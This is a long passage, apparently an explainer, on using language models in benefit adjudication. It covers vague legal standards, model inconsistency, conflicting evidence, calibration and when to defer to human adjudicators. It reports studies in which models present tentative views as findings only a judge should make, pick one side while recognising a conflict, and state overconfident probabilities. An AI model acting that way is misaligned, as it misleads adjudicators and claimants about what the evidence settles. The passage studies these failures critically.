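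Hart thought that officials in such borderline cases have to make a choice, because the law doesn't contain the answer. Ronald Dworkin, his best-known critic, replied that the principles behind the law usually point to a right answer, even when lawyers disagree about it. The dispute matters for testing models because, if Hart was right, some cases have no correct label to score a model against. Dworkin's view implies that such cases usually have a correct label, but there is no agreed way to check it.

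Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "80 hours a month", from standards, such as "good cause". A rule fixes most of its content in advance, while a standard leaves much of it to whoever decides the case. Someone with 79 hours fails the rule however good their excuse, but they can work that out themselves, whereas someone who quits a job for what they believe is good cause can't be sure it counts until an adjudicator decides. In a 1992 article, the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule tends to be worth writing when the same situation comes up often. Benefits agencies see the same situations thousands of times a year, which helps explain why they write so much guidance.

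Rules can also be vague. The Medicaid rule specifies an exact number of hours, but community service counts only if it has "a structured program" under an established organization. A person who cooks every week for an informal neighborhood group could know exactly how many hours they worked but not whether they qualify.

### From a standard to a list of factors

Agency guides make a standard easier to apply by listing what to consider. For a pay cut, Colorado's guide lists the same considerations as the Act, such as the employer's finances and the treatment of coworkers. The guide, as Afane and colleagues quote it, also has a firm rule that losing overtime or a shift differential (extra pay for unpopular hours) is not unreasonable unless the employer had guaranteed that pay. If $10 of the original $35 had been a night-shift supplement, that fact alone could decide the case against the worker.

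The list converts part of the vague criterion into ordinary facts:

| Consideration | What the file shows | What could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Local pay | $32 to $38, above the new rate | nothing needed |
| Employer's finances | "budget constraints", no figures | a question to the employer |
| Who took the cut | nothing | a question to either side |
| Whether colleagues accepted it | nothing | a question to the employer |
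| State of the economy | nothing | public statistics |
| Guaranteed or extra pay | an hourly rate, no breakdown | a payslip or contract |

Suppose the answers support different conclusions. Every colleague took the same cut and stayed, and the employer was losing money, but the new rate is $7 below the bottom of the local range. The guide assigns no weights to these facts, so a reader who has all of them must still decide which matter more, and further questions would only delay that decision.

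An agency can use a version of the range method to decide whether it needs all the answers. The reader imagines the least favorable plausible answers and considers whether any sensible adjudicator would then decide differently. If the employer had cut the rate from $35 to $34.75, it is hard to think of answers that would make the cut unreasonable, and it is nearly as hard to think of answers that would make a cut to $12 reasonable. For a cut to $25, the answers could plausibly change the result, so they are worth getting. This test softens SPEC's principle that any missing factor blocks a determination, but it relies on someone's judgment about what sensible adjudicators would do.

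### Five models and 56 vague rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how far models disagree about what a vague rule requires. The test used 56 principles from the constitution Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models. Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with each principle. For 20 of the 56, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the principle that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in more than 85 percent.

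These principles are vaguer than most benefit law and come without a list of factors, so the rates probably overstate what an agency would see. The more useful results concern what reduced the disagreement. The team measured it with entropy. If a share p of the verdicts is "complies", then

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The value is 0 when all verdicts agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five models, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97.

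Telling the models how to read a rule generally helped. The researchers adapted 12 reading strategies from courts' conventions, such as keeping strictly to the wording or reading broadly in light of the purpose. They tested these on 5,000 conversations and the five principles with the most disagreement. Average entropy was at or near its highest when the models had no strategy, though the best strategies varied by principle. Without a strategy, all five models leaned toward broad readings, some more than others. An agency that changes model suppliers could therefore change its reading of "good cause" without anyone deciding to.

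Rewriting the rules worked even better. In this test, a single model applied the 12 strategies, and entropy measured how much its verdicts differed. The principle "Your response must discourage and oppose torture" (the full version also covers slavery and cruelty) had an entropy of 0.265. After another model changed the wording to "must not promote or condone", the entropy fell to 0.027.

But the new wording seems to be a different rule. A reply that never mentions torture arguably breaks the first version and satisfies the second. Most of the seven people who compared the two saw no substantial change in meaning, which suggests that such a shift could easily go unnoticed. He, Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves consistency but doesn't guarantee the result the rulemaker intended. An agency could likewise get near-perfect agreement by replacing "unreasonable reduction"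 with "a cut of more than 20 percent", but a software team has no authority to amend the statute.

### The same question 20 times

A single model can also give different answers to the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, collected 500 federal appeals that judges had decided two to one. They used OpenAI's o1 to condense each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, with the names changed. They then asked three models each question 20 times, using the settings that should make the answers as repeatable as possible.

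| Model | Questions with changing answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A legal expert reviewed pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the interests differently in each answer. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, similarly suggests that several answers may be viable when the law allows more than one approach. This is still a problem for a claimant whose result depends on which run the agency used.

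These cases were unusually hard, and the models date from 2024. The reasoning model o1 changed its answer on 14 of the 50 questions it received. Newer models may well be steadier, but chance is not the only thing that can change an answer. In an experiment described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?*, an irrelevant remark, such as one praising the color red, could change a model's answer to a legal question.

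### Whether agreement shows correctness

Running the model several times and taking the most common answer can make accuracy better or worse. If five runs were independent and each had a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority would be right about 68 percent of the time, but if each had only a 40 percent chance, the majority would be right about 32 percent of the time. Runs of one model also aren't independent, because they share the same training, and a bias that affects one run will probably affect the rest.

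Even when Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times, that answer was a poor predictor of the court's decision. It was unanimous on 447 of the 500 questions, which account for 8,940 of its 10,000 answers. Overall, 52.9 percent of its answers, or about 5,290, agreed with the court. Even if all of those were on the unanimous questions, the agreement rate there would be only 5,290 ÷ 8,940, or 59 percent. The court's majority is an imperfect measure of correctness, since one judge in three dissented each time.

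Agreement between different models is somewhat better evidence, though it has the same weakness. The three models agreed with one another on 70 to 79 percent of answers, far more than any of them agreed with the courts. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have favored one side, or that similar training leads models to similar answers. In a benefits office, a one-sided case summary could likewise lead models to agree on a wrong answer.

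Two models could also each give consistent answers that contradict the other's. Suppose one labels the cut to $25 unreasonable on every run and another labels it reasonable on every run. Repeating the question to either model would suggest that the matter was settled, although the answer depended on which model the agency had bought. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, calls the choice of model "an exercise of legal judgment".

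Taking the consensus of several answers is no better at revealing missing facts. In the Colorado study, it lowered GPT 5.2's score on undetermined cases from 90 to 58 percent.

If a model's verdict on "unreasonable" changes between runs, or between a narrow and a broad reading, the case is probably borderline and the adjudicator should know that. Stable verdicts are less informative because they don't establish that the case is clear.

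### Models compared with judges

Human decisions on standards vary too, and for reasons the law may not recognise. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal in a war crimes case, varying whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges. GPT-4o, like law students in the same experiment, followed precedent and ignored sympathy, and no prompt Posner and Saran tried made it behave more like the judges.

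University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a later experiment that Posner described in an April 2026 lecture. Judges and models had to decide which state's law governed a road accident, some under a fixed rule and others under a flexible standard. The models applied the law with complete consistency and no mistakes, while the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors.

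Departures from the textbook answer can sensibly be scored as mistakes under the fixed rule, but under a flexible standard, a judge who departs from it may be using the discretion that the standard grants. The same problem arises with benefits. Ignoring sympathy would protect an applicant whose letter is blunt or badly written. But Colorado's list of considerations is open-ended, so a model that considers only the listed factors could miss an unusual circumstance that makes a pay cut unreasonable. Neither experiment tested this, because both were about appeals and choice of law, not hardship at work.

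### Who should decide what is "unreasonable"

One position is that the model should propose a judgment, give its reasons, and flag "unreasonable" as the contested term. The main argument is that two workers with the same pay cut should get the same answer, which at present may depend on who opens the file. A model given a written interpretation of the term can apply it to every claim, and the agency can publish and correct that interpretation. The adjudicator can still disagree. A proposal also gives the claimant something definite to challenge, which a yes-or-no field would not.

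The opposing position is that the legislature gave this discretion to an official, who has to answer for using it. If Hart was right that borderline cases require a choice, a model's proposal is a choice made without the authority to make it. Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's decision would lack the kind of reasons a valid decision needs, because its output comes from correlations in legal texts. Posner also objected in the lecture that the reasons a model writes may not be what produced its answer. For close calls, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

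Posner also described a gap between how judges justify their decisions and how they reach them, which weakens the objection about reasons. Accountability is a stronger ground for objecting. A claimant can appeal an official's ruling, and a supervisor can question the official, but those protections mean little if the official merely adopted a model's draft. Consistency is also a drawback when a model applies "unreasonable" too narrowly, because it repeats the error for every claimant, as a faulty program would.

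Both sides could probably accept the model proposing a judgment in a clear case, such as the cut from $35 to $12. They differ over cases like the cut to $25, and none of these studies compared adjudicators who received a proposed judgment with adjudicators who received only the organised facts. Until a study does, it seems safer for the model to set out the considerations and the best argument each way, and leave the conclusion blank. If the replies showed that the whole team took the cut, the note might read: "The new rate is 29 percent lower and $7 below the local range. The employer supplied accounts showing a loss, and all six colleagues accepted the same cut. The local rate supports the worker's case, while the losses and equal treatment support the employer's. The guide does not rank these factors. The adjudicator needs to decide whether the reduction was unreasonable and record why."

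## Conflicting accounts: detecting, weighing and reporting them

An adjudicator can weigh an employer's losses against a low wage only if both sides accept that the losses and the wage are real. Often they don't, and the file contains two values for one fact. Such a conflict is harder to spot in a finished determination than a missing fact, because a model that picks one value can support it with a genuine quotation, and the reader may never learn that the file also contains evidence against it.

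### Real conflicts and apparent ones

Conflicts in a case file come in several forms:

| Sources of the conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| Claimant and employer | The worker denies accepting a new pay rate, and the employer insists that the worker accepted it. |
| Statement and document | A farm manager tells inspectors that the farm has bought no treatment chemicals in 30 days, but a record from two weeks earlier shows a purchase of two tons. |
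| Older and newer record | A lease from January lists four people in a home, and a form from June lists three. |
| Two parts of one statement | A worker writes "I walked out as soon as they told me" and later "I finished the week". |

The farm example comes from a Chinese benchmark on environmental enforcement, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench*.

Some of these disagreements disappear on a closer look. If one of the four people moved out in April, the lease and the form are both right, and the month of the claim determines which one matters. Definitions can also differ. A worker who reports $1,120 a week and an employer who reports $1,400 may be describing the same pay, one after deductions and the other before. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which sources name different American universities as the biggest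 because some count online students and others don't.

A model should identify the person, date, unit and definition for each value before it reports a conflict. If both statements can be true, there may be nothing to resolve. But the model shouldn't invent an explanation. Deductions of 20 percent would explain the difference between $1,120 and $1,400, but so would an employer's mistake. The model should have a payslip or an answer from the worker before it treats $1,120 as net pay.

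### The pay-cut case with two accounts

Suppose the worker in the pay-cut case never found a text message. In its March 13 reply, the employer writes, "They accepted the new rate." In a call on March 20, the worker answers, "I never accepted it. I told Dana on Monday I wasn't doing it for $25."

The two statements may not conflict, because "accepted" is the employer's conclusion about what happened. The employer may mean that the worker agreed aloud, signed a form, or simply kept coming in until Friday. If the employer means only the last of these, both sides could agree that the worker protested on Monday and then worked four more days. An adjudicator would then have to interpret the condition to decide whether working those days counts as accepting the new terms, and it wouldn't matter who was more believable.

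The model should therefore draft a question for the employer: "What did the worker say or do that you took as acceptance, when, and who was there?" If the employer replies that Dana, the manager, announced the cut on Monday and the worker said "fine", the two sides now disagree about a single conversation.

The next step is to apply the rule to each version to see whether the conflict is material. If the cut was unreasonable and the worker earned enough, the worker's version leads to approval and the employer's to denial on this ground, so the conflict is material. A dispute over whether the conversation took place before or after lunch would not be material. If several facts are in dispute, the model has to try the combinations, as it does with unknown facts.

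The model then checks whether the rules give one source precedence. Social Security regulations, for example, treat a birth certificate or religious record made before the person turned five as the best evidence of age. Medicaid's income rule doesn't require choosing between two income figures when both fall on the same side of the limit. According to Afane and colleagues, state agencies' guides for unemployment claims also cover how to weigh conflicting evidence, though Colorado's guide isn't public. Afane and colleagues quote two conditions for pay cuts, but neither gives precedence to the worker's or the employer's account.

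Without such a rule, the model shouldn't make one up. Preferring the newest record seems sensible for an address, but it could favor an account that someone changed after learning what the law requires. Preferring documents over statements would have led to a serious error in the Caldwell case, where the employer's owner had signed the questionnaires attributed to the worker.

If no precedence rule applies, the model should ask for anything that might settle the point, such as a rota note or an account from Dana or a colleague who was in the room. The agency must also put the employer's new allegation to the worker. Meanwhile, the flag for the adjudicator could read: "Disputed: whether the worker accepted $25 an hour. Employer, March 13: 'They accepted the new rate.' Worker, March 20: 'I told Dana on Monday I wasn't doing it for $25.' The employer has since written that the worker said 'fine'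 to Dana. Nobody has asked Dana. The claim fails on this ground if the employer is right."

### Models that see both sides and pick one

A model may not report a conflict even when it is allowed to. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested four models on 150 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims that people had checked against evidence from the web. Annotators had labelled the evidence on all 150 as conflicting. The models received that evidence and could answer "supports", "refutes", "not enough information" or "conflicting".

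The main prompt strongly favored the right answer. It described four situations that call for "conflicting", told the models not to turn a mixed case into "refutes", and gave three examples that all ended in "conflicting". A neutral prompt gave only a brief explanation of each label. The table shows how often each model still chose a side:

| Model | Detailed prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
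| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% |

An agency that only adds "conflicting" to a list of options will probably get results closer to those in the right-hand column. The detailed instructions also led the models to report fewer conflicts when the evidence pointed one way, so they didn't work just by making the models more cautious.

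Xu then asked each model, in a new conversation, whether the same evidence contained material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised both sides in 29 of the 44 cases where it had picked one, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. When they did, they always quoted a passage for each side. The question didn't work reliably enough on the other two models to draw a conclusion. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 often seem to identify the conflict but still pick one side, much as other models identify a missing fact and answer anyway.

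Making the models first list the evidence for each side helped only partly. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of choosing a side fell from 29.3 to 18 percent, but its rate of falsely reporting a conflict rose from 9 to 20 percent.

Voting can also hide a conflict. Xu ran a panel of three older models that decided by majority. In 13 of 27 cases where the panel wrongly chose a side, one member had declined to choose and was outvoted. When a single vote for "conflicting" was enough to stop the panel, its rate of choosing a side fell from 18.7 to 10 percent, but its accuracy on one-sided claims also fell, from 78 to 67 percent. An agency that runs several models should at least show the adjudicator any dissenting answer.

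Xu turned off or minimised the models' reasoning, so they might do better with it on. The labels are also debatable. For example, the evidence on whether face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen, refutes the claim for healthy people but adds a qualification about long use of N95 masks by patients with lung disease. Many careful readers would answer "refutes". When two people reviewed 20 claims to decide which conflicts should stay open, one chose three and the other chose two, with no overlap. The percentages therefore measure disagreement with the dataset's labels, not confirmed mistakes.

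Xu argues that searching for more evidence can't fix this error, because the model already has both sides. That is true when the evidence is a fixed set of web pages, but an agency can still call Dana.

### A separate search for contradictions

Detection works better as a task of its own. Liu and colleagues split a text into single claims and have a model compare each claim with each source separately, labelling the source as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one source supports it and at least one contradicts it. They also measure how one-sided the disagreement is:

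contradicting sources ÷ (supporting sources + contradicting sources).

If three sources support a claim and one contradicts it, the result is 0.25.

On 2,293 test items, Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90.1 percent of the conflicts and correctly reported no conflict in 97.7 percent of the other items. The items are general questions rather than case files, and about half of the conflicts come from collections in which researchers had planted false passages, which may be easier to spot than an honest difference in memory. Some items count as conflicts only because a town's population changed between two documents, so a benefits system that used the same labels might query every pay rise.

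The model has to compare the accounts source by source. Giving it all the documents at once is faster, but Liu and colleagues warn that models then tend to merge or overlook contradictory details. Even with separate comparisons, models have trouble with contradictions within a single document. These caused 11 of the 50 errors the team examined by hand, and a long letter from a claimant could easily contain such a contradiction.

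Liu and colleagues had three models write reports on 100 topics from sources that disagreed, and found that general advice to be balanced helped little. With a plain prompt, 51.3 percent of the claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's reports were in conflict. Telling the model to hedge lowered this to 50.4 percent, and detailed rules on attribution and uncertainty lowered it to 50.2 percent. Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with the detailed rules than with the plain prompt.

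The scoring may hide some improvement, though, because it can count "The employer reports that the worker agreed, and the worker denies it" as two one-sided claims, even though that sentence is exactly what an adjudicator needs.

Telling a model about the particular conflict was more useful. In a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, four models answered again after being told that their sources disagreed. On those questions, they corrected between 37 and 74 percent of their wrong answers and changed fewer than 4 percent of their right answers to wrong ones. The questions had known correct answers, which a dispute about a conversation may never have.

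### Contradictions in enforcement files

The test by Yang and colleagues is closer to an adjudicator's work. They built it from real enforcement materials, such as inspection records, monitoring reports and interview transcripts. But GPT-5.5 wrote the items that contradict this evidence, and people reviewed them before adding them to the files.

In one file, official samples from a livestock farm's outlet averaged 0.87 milligrams of phosphate per liter, above the limit of 0.5. The farm's own monitor averaged 0.31 on the same day. A reader has to notice that the farm's probe was about three meters downstream and that its report had no calibration record. Because the locations differ, both readings may be accurate, but only the official one measures what came out of the outlet.

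The five models with the best overall results scored between 22.5 and 29.1 out of 100 on the contradiction task. GPT-5.5 scored 26.4, although it scored 97.3 on extracting evidence from similar files. Part of that gap comes from stricter marking. The extraction task required 80 percent of the expected evidence, while the contradiction task required exact lists of the valid and contradictory items and the right reason for each. A model could find the contradiction and still fail because it left one valid item off its list.

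Even so, a model that fills in a table of facts correctly may not detect when two entries can't both be right. After extraction, a program can catch some of these mismatches by comparing dates and amounts in rows about the same fact. It will miss those that depend on knowing what a downstream sample measures.

### When to stop asking and decide

SPEC treats any conflict between claimant and employer over a fact that decides the case as a critical gap and sends it for fact-finding. This prevents a model from accepting the employer's account merely because it came last.

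But the same rule can't settle a case. Dana may repeat that the worker said "fine", the worker may repeat the denial, and nobody else may have been there. The adjudicator then has to decide whose account is more likely true, or rely on the burden of proof. The Colorado benchmark didn't test conflicting accounts, so its results don't show how SPEC would handle them.

The system could therefore mark whether each conflict is new or remains after both sides have replied. New conflicts would go to fact-finding, and the remaining ones would go to the adjudicator for a decision.

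A model could also weigh the accounts, perhaps as a probability, but the result depends heavily on how often the witness would make a false report. Suppose the two accounts start out equally likely, and a colleague then reports hearing the worker refuse. If the colleague would report this 60 percent of the time when it was true and 10 percent when it was false, the odds become 6 to 1 in the worker's favor, or about 86 percent. If the colleague is a close friend who would report it 40 percent of the time even when it was false, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent.

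The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has measured how often colleagues report things that didn't happen, so the model would have to make up the percentages.

The calculation does show why counting documents is a mistake. Statements from two independent colleagues of the first kind would raise the odds to 36 to 1, but if the second colleague is only repeating what the first one said, the odds should stay at 6 to 1. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model changed a correct answer about chewing gum in Singapore because several authoritative-looking sources agreed on the wrong one. An employer's reply, a personnel form and a manager's email could all repeat one person's memory, so it helps if a model traces them back to that person.

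A model that weighs evidence may present its view as a ruling. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark based on real Korean court decisions, tests for this and calls it "adjudicative overreach". Models had to accept or reject prepared statements, some of which made findings that only a judge should make, such as declaring that facts were established. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.882 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.877, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.664 and Llama 3.1 8B only 0.412. GPT-4o accepted a summary that argued for a different legal outcome from the court's.

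Stronger models can evidently recognise most overreach in someone else's writing. The benchmark didn't test whether they avoid it in their own notes, where "the worker probably refused" can easily become "the worker refused".

### What a model can say about credibility

Both sides in an unemployment claim have money at stake, since an employer's tax rate often depends on how many former workers collect benefits. An adjudicator therefore can't simply trust either side's account, but testing an account is different from judging the person who gave it. In 2016, the US Social Security Administration dropped the word "credibility" from its guidance on claimants' symptoms and told its staff that they weren't examining anyone's character.

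A model can test an account without deciding who is honest. It can check whether each version fits the facts that both sides accept, such as the shift records. It can note who witnessed the conversation and who only heard about it, which matters if a personnel officer wrote the employer's reply. It can point out where an account changed and what question prompted it, because a new detail may only mean that nobody had asked about it before. *TriBench-Ko* includes a related task, identifying what each piece of evidence is meant to prove, and GPT-5.4 got about 85 percent of those judgments right.

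Looking for signs of lying in the wording is much riskier. Yang and colleagues also had models label answers in simulated enforcement interviews as vague, evasive, concealing, deceptive or misleading. Their five leading models scored between 61.7 and 65 out of 100 on single answers, even with a summary of the case for comparison. The "vague" label would be especially dangerous in a benefits office. A personnel department that answers such letters every week will rarely sound vague, but a worker who writes "I sort of told her no" may be hiding something, or may be nervous, tired or writing in a second language.

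Group membership can also influence a model, and the effect may be hard to detect. *TriBench-Ko* changed legally irrelevant details in court decisions, such as gender or nationality. GPT-5.4 answered 65 percent of the gender items correctly, compared with 90 percent for nationality and 100 percent for social and economic status. This is weak evidence of bias, because the samples are small and the gender items may have been harder, but it is still a good reason for an agency to run its own test.

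Such a test should vary the writing as well as the name. One version of the worker's statement could read "told dana monday no way im doing it for 25", and another "On Monday I informed my manager, Dana, that I would not work for $25 an hour." Both report the same refusal. If the model finds the second version more convincing, the agency shouldn't let it comment on whose account is more likely.

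## Deferring to a person: when it pays and what it requires

An agency may want to refer files that look complete but that the model may have misread, as well as disputes that more questions can't settle. Every referral takes staff time, so the agency needs a way to choose which cases to send.

### The cost rule

One way to decide when to defer is to compare the expected losses from deciding and deferring. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow (1970), who derived the best rule for a program that sorts items into categories and can decline to sort an item for a known penalty.

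For a benefit claim, let p be the probability that the claimant qualifies. A wrongful approval costs a, a wrongful denial costs d, and deferring costs c, which covers staff time and delay. The expected costs are

- approve: (1 − p) × a
- deny: p × d
- defer: c

Deferring has a higher expected loss than denying when p is below c/d, and a higher expected loss than approving when p is above 1 − c/a. Suppose an agency considers a wrongful denial four times as bad as a wrongful approval and a referral half as bad as a wrongful approval, so that a = 1, d = 4 and c = 0.5. It should then deny below p = 0.125, approve above p = 0.5, and defer in between. At p = 0.3, for example, the expected loss is 0.7 for approving, 1.2 for denying and 0.5 for deferring.

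A backlog raises c because each referred claimant waits longer, and the range for deferring shrinks:

| Cost of deferring (c) | Deny below | Defer between | Approve above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.175 and 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 or more | 0.2 | never | 0.2 |

With these numbers, a backlog mostly turns referrals into approvals, because a wrongful approval is the less serious mistake. But a claimant with p = 0.15 would be referred to an adjudicator in a quiet month (c = 0.5) and denied in a busy one (c = 0.7) with the same file.

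The rule also assumes that the adjudicator is always right. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44 percent of SNAP denials are incorrect. If adjudicators wrongly denied just 10 percent of the eligible people referred to them, the expected loss from deferring would be 0.5 + (0.1 × 4p), and the range in the example would narrow to about 0.14–0.36.

A method called learning to defer estimates how accurate the model and the adjudicators each are on different kinds of case. Suppose the model is right on 80 percent of both pay-cut claims and earnings calculations, while adjudicators are right on 95 percent of the first and 75 percent of the second. Referring the pay-cut claims to adjudicators would improve accuracy, but referring the calculations would reduce it. The method needs past cases with reliable answers, and most agencies only have a record of what their adjudicators decided. An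 agency that treats those decisions as correct will estimate its adjudicators' accuracy at 100 percent.

### Risk and coverage

An agency can also set a cut-off by testing the model on past claims. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, describe a system that answers only when its confidence score reaches a threshold and leaves the rest to people. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With ten invented claims, three of which the model gets wrong, the results might be:

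| Confidence threshold | Claims decided | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |

An agency can plot risk against coverage for every threshold and choose an acceptable point on the resulting risk-coverage curve. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, recommends reporting the review time next to the curve. For example, if the model decides 70 percent of 1,000 claims, staff review the other 300, which takes 100 hours at 20 minutes each.

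The curve depends on whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, which is a separate property from calibration. If a model is calibrated, the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence, for example, are right 80 percent of the time. Luo and colleagues point out that neither property guarantees the other. A model that reports 70 percent confidence on all ten claims and gets seven right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to pick which three to refer. If a model instead reports 99 percent on its right answers and 95 percent on its wrong ones, it is badly calibrated, but referring every answer below 97 percent would catch all its errors.

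The second model would be more useful to an agency that sets its threshold from past results. It would be dangerous to use with the cost rule, because that rule treats the reported number as a real probability.

### Stated confidence

The easiest way to get a value for p is to ask the model. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that the reply is just more generated text. On this view, a model has learned how people express confidence, which is a poor guide to how often its own answers are right.

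Recent tests suggest that this is truer of some models than others. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. It used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90 percent confidence scores 0.81, while a right one scores 0.01. Guessing among the four options and always reporting 25 percent would average 0.1875.

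Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). The paper emphasises that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but its score and Claude's are the same to three decimals. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

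Some of the questions could only be answered by someone who had been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models generally reported about 25 percent confidence on these, which is encouraging. But the kiosk question is obviously unanswerable for a model, while a claim with one missing fact can look complete.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98 percent on its most confident group of answers, but its accuracy on them was about 82 percent. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated with clean evidence and slightly overconfident with buried evidence.

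A gap like GPT-5.6 Sol's would change the decision under the cost rule. Suppose a model is 98 percent sure that a claimant is ineligible, so p = 0.02. Denying the claim then appears to have an expected cost of 0.02 × 4 = 0.08, far less than the 0.5 for deferring. If such judgments are right only 82 percent of the time, p is 0.18, the expected cost of denying is 0.72, and the agency should defer.

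Choosing cases by a model's confidence can make the problem worse. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open mathematical problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of resolving. It estimated its chances at 61.7 percent on average, but resolved only 10.3 percent of the problems. Benefit claims are much easier than open problems, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over. The selection effect might, though, because the cases where a model is most confident tend to include those where it has overestimated most. An agency should measure accuracy on the claims that pass its confidence threshold separately from overall accuracy.

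### A second model as a check

Disagreement between two models can serve as a warning even without a confidence estimate from either. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested models on passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case. The models had to choose which of five rulings the passage cited the case for, or answer "none of these". Demir removed the correct ruling from 1,670 of the 5,314 items. Six language models still picked a ruling in 38 to 86 percent of those items. JEV, the fixed-answer model from the clinical-trial study, did so in 30 percent, but it also answered "none" in 26 percent of the items that did contain the correct ruling.

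Demir then accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a cheaper fixed-answer model agreed. On the items held back for this test, the results were:

| Setup | Correct | Wrong ruling | Unnecessary review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 78.5% | 18.4% | 3.0% |
| Gemini, if the second model agrees | 78.0% | 9.4% | 12.7% |

If a wrong ruling is k times as bad as an unnecessary review, the total loss is 18.4k + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4k + 12.7 with the check. The check gives the lower total when k is above 1.08, so it is worthwhile even if a wrong ruling is only slightly worse than an unnecessary review. At k = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person.

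Demir knows of no measured value of k for legal research and argues that whoever uses the tool should choose one. The same is true of a, d and c in a benefits office. A software supplier shouldn't decide how much worse it is to deny a family food aid than to overpay them.

### Why a high probability is not enough

A more basic objection to the cost rule is that it can decide a claim from what other people did, when a claimant is owed a decision based on evidence about their own case. Suppose an agency's records show that nine in ten people who quit within a week of a pay cut had objected to it first. Under the rule, the agency could then approve the worker in the pay-cut case without anyone asking whether the worker had objected. If the records instead showed that only one in ten had objected, the agency would deny the claim, even though this worker might have a text message refusing the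 new rate.

Afane and colleagues object that research on selective prediction treats withholding a decision on insufficient evidence as a trade-off to optimise, whereas in adjudication it is a procedural requirement. They also distinguish calibration, which concerns how sure a model should be of its answer given the available information, from the question an adjudicator has to settle first, which is whether there is enough information to answer at all.

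The cost rule is much harder to defend for denials than for approvals, because a worker who is denied on the basis of averages loses a claim that nobody has investigated. For approvals, a defender could fairly reply that adjudicators rely on general experience too, and that a worker with a 90 percent chance of qualifying would rather have the money now than answer another letter. But lawmakers can already allow such shortcuts openly, as Medicaid does when it accepts an applicant's word. A threshold inside a program has no such authority, and it could move whenever the backlog changed.

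The two approaches can work together if the sufficiency check comes first. If a material fact is missing, the system asks or defers, whatever the value of p. If every material fact is present, the model may still have misread the file or misapplied the rule, and the cost rule is a reasonable way to decide whether a person should check. The order matters because models often fail to withhold a decision when a fact is missing, as the Colorado and Korean tests showed, so a system that relied only on a confidence score would decide many of those files anyway.

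### What a referral should contain

A referral that reads "Probably eligible, 78 percent confidence, please review" leaves the adjudicator to read the whole file again to find out what was wrong. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* distinguishes a general refusal from a specific request, such as asking for proof of a certificate. It also notes that a missing phone number and a missing mandatory license don't have the same consequences. For the pay-cut case, a better referral might contain:

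| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Open condition | Whether the worker objected to $25 an hour before leaving on March 6 |
| Evidence | Claim form, March 9: "My pay went from $35 to $25 on March 2." Neither side mentions an objection |
| If the worker objected | The claim depends on whether the cut was unreasonable |
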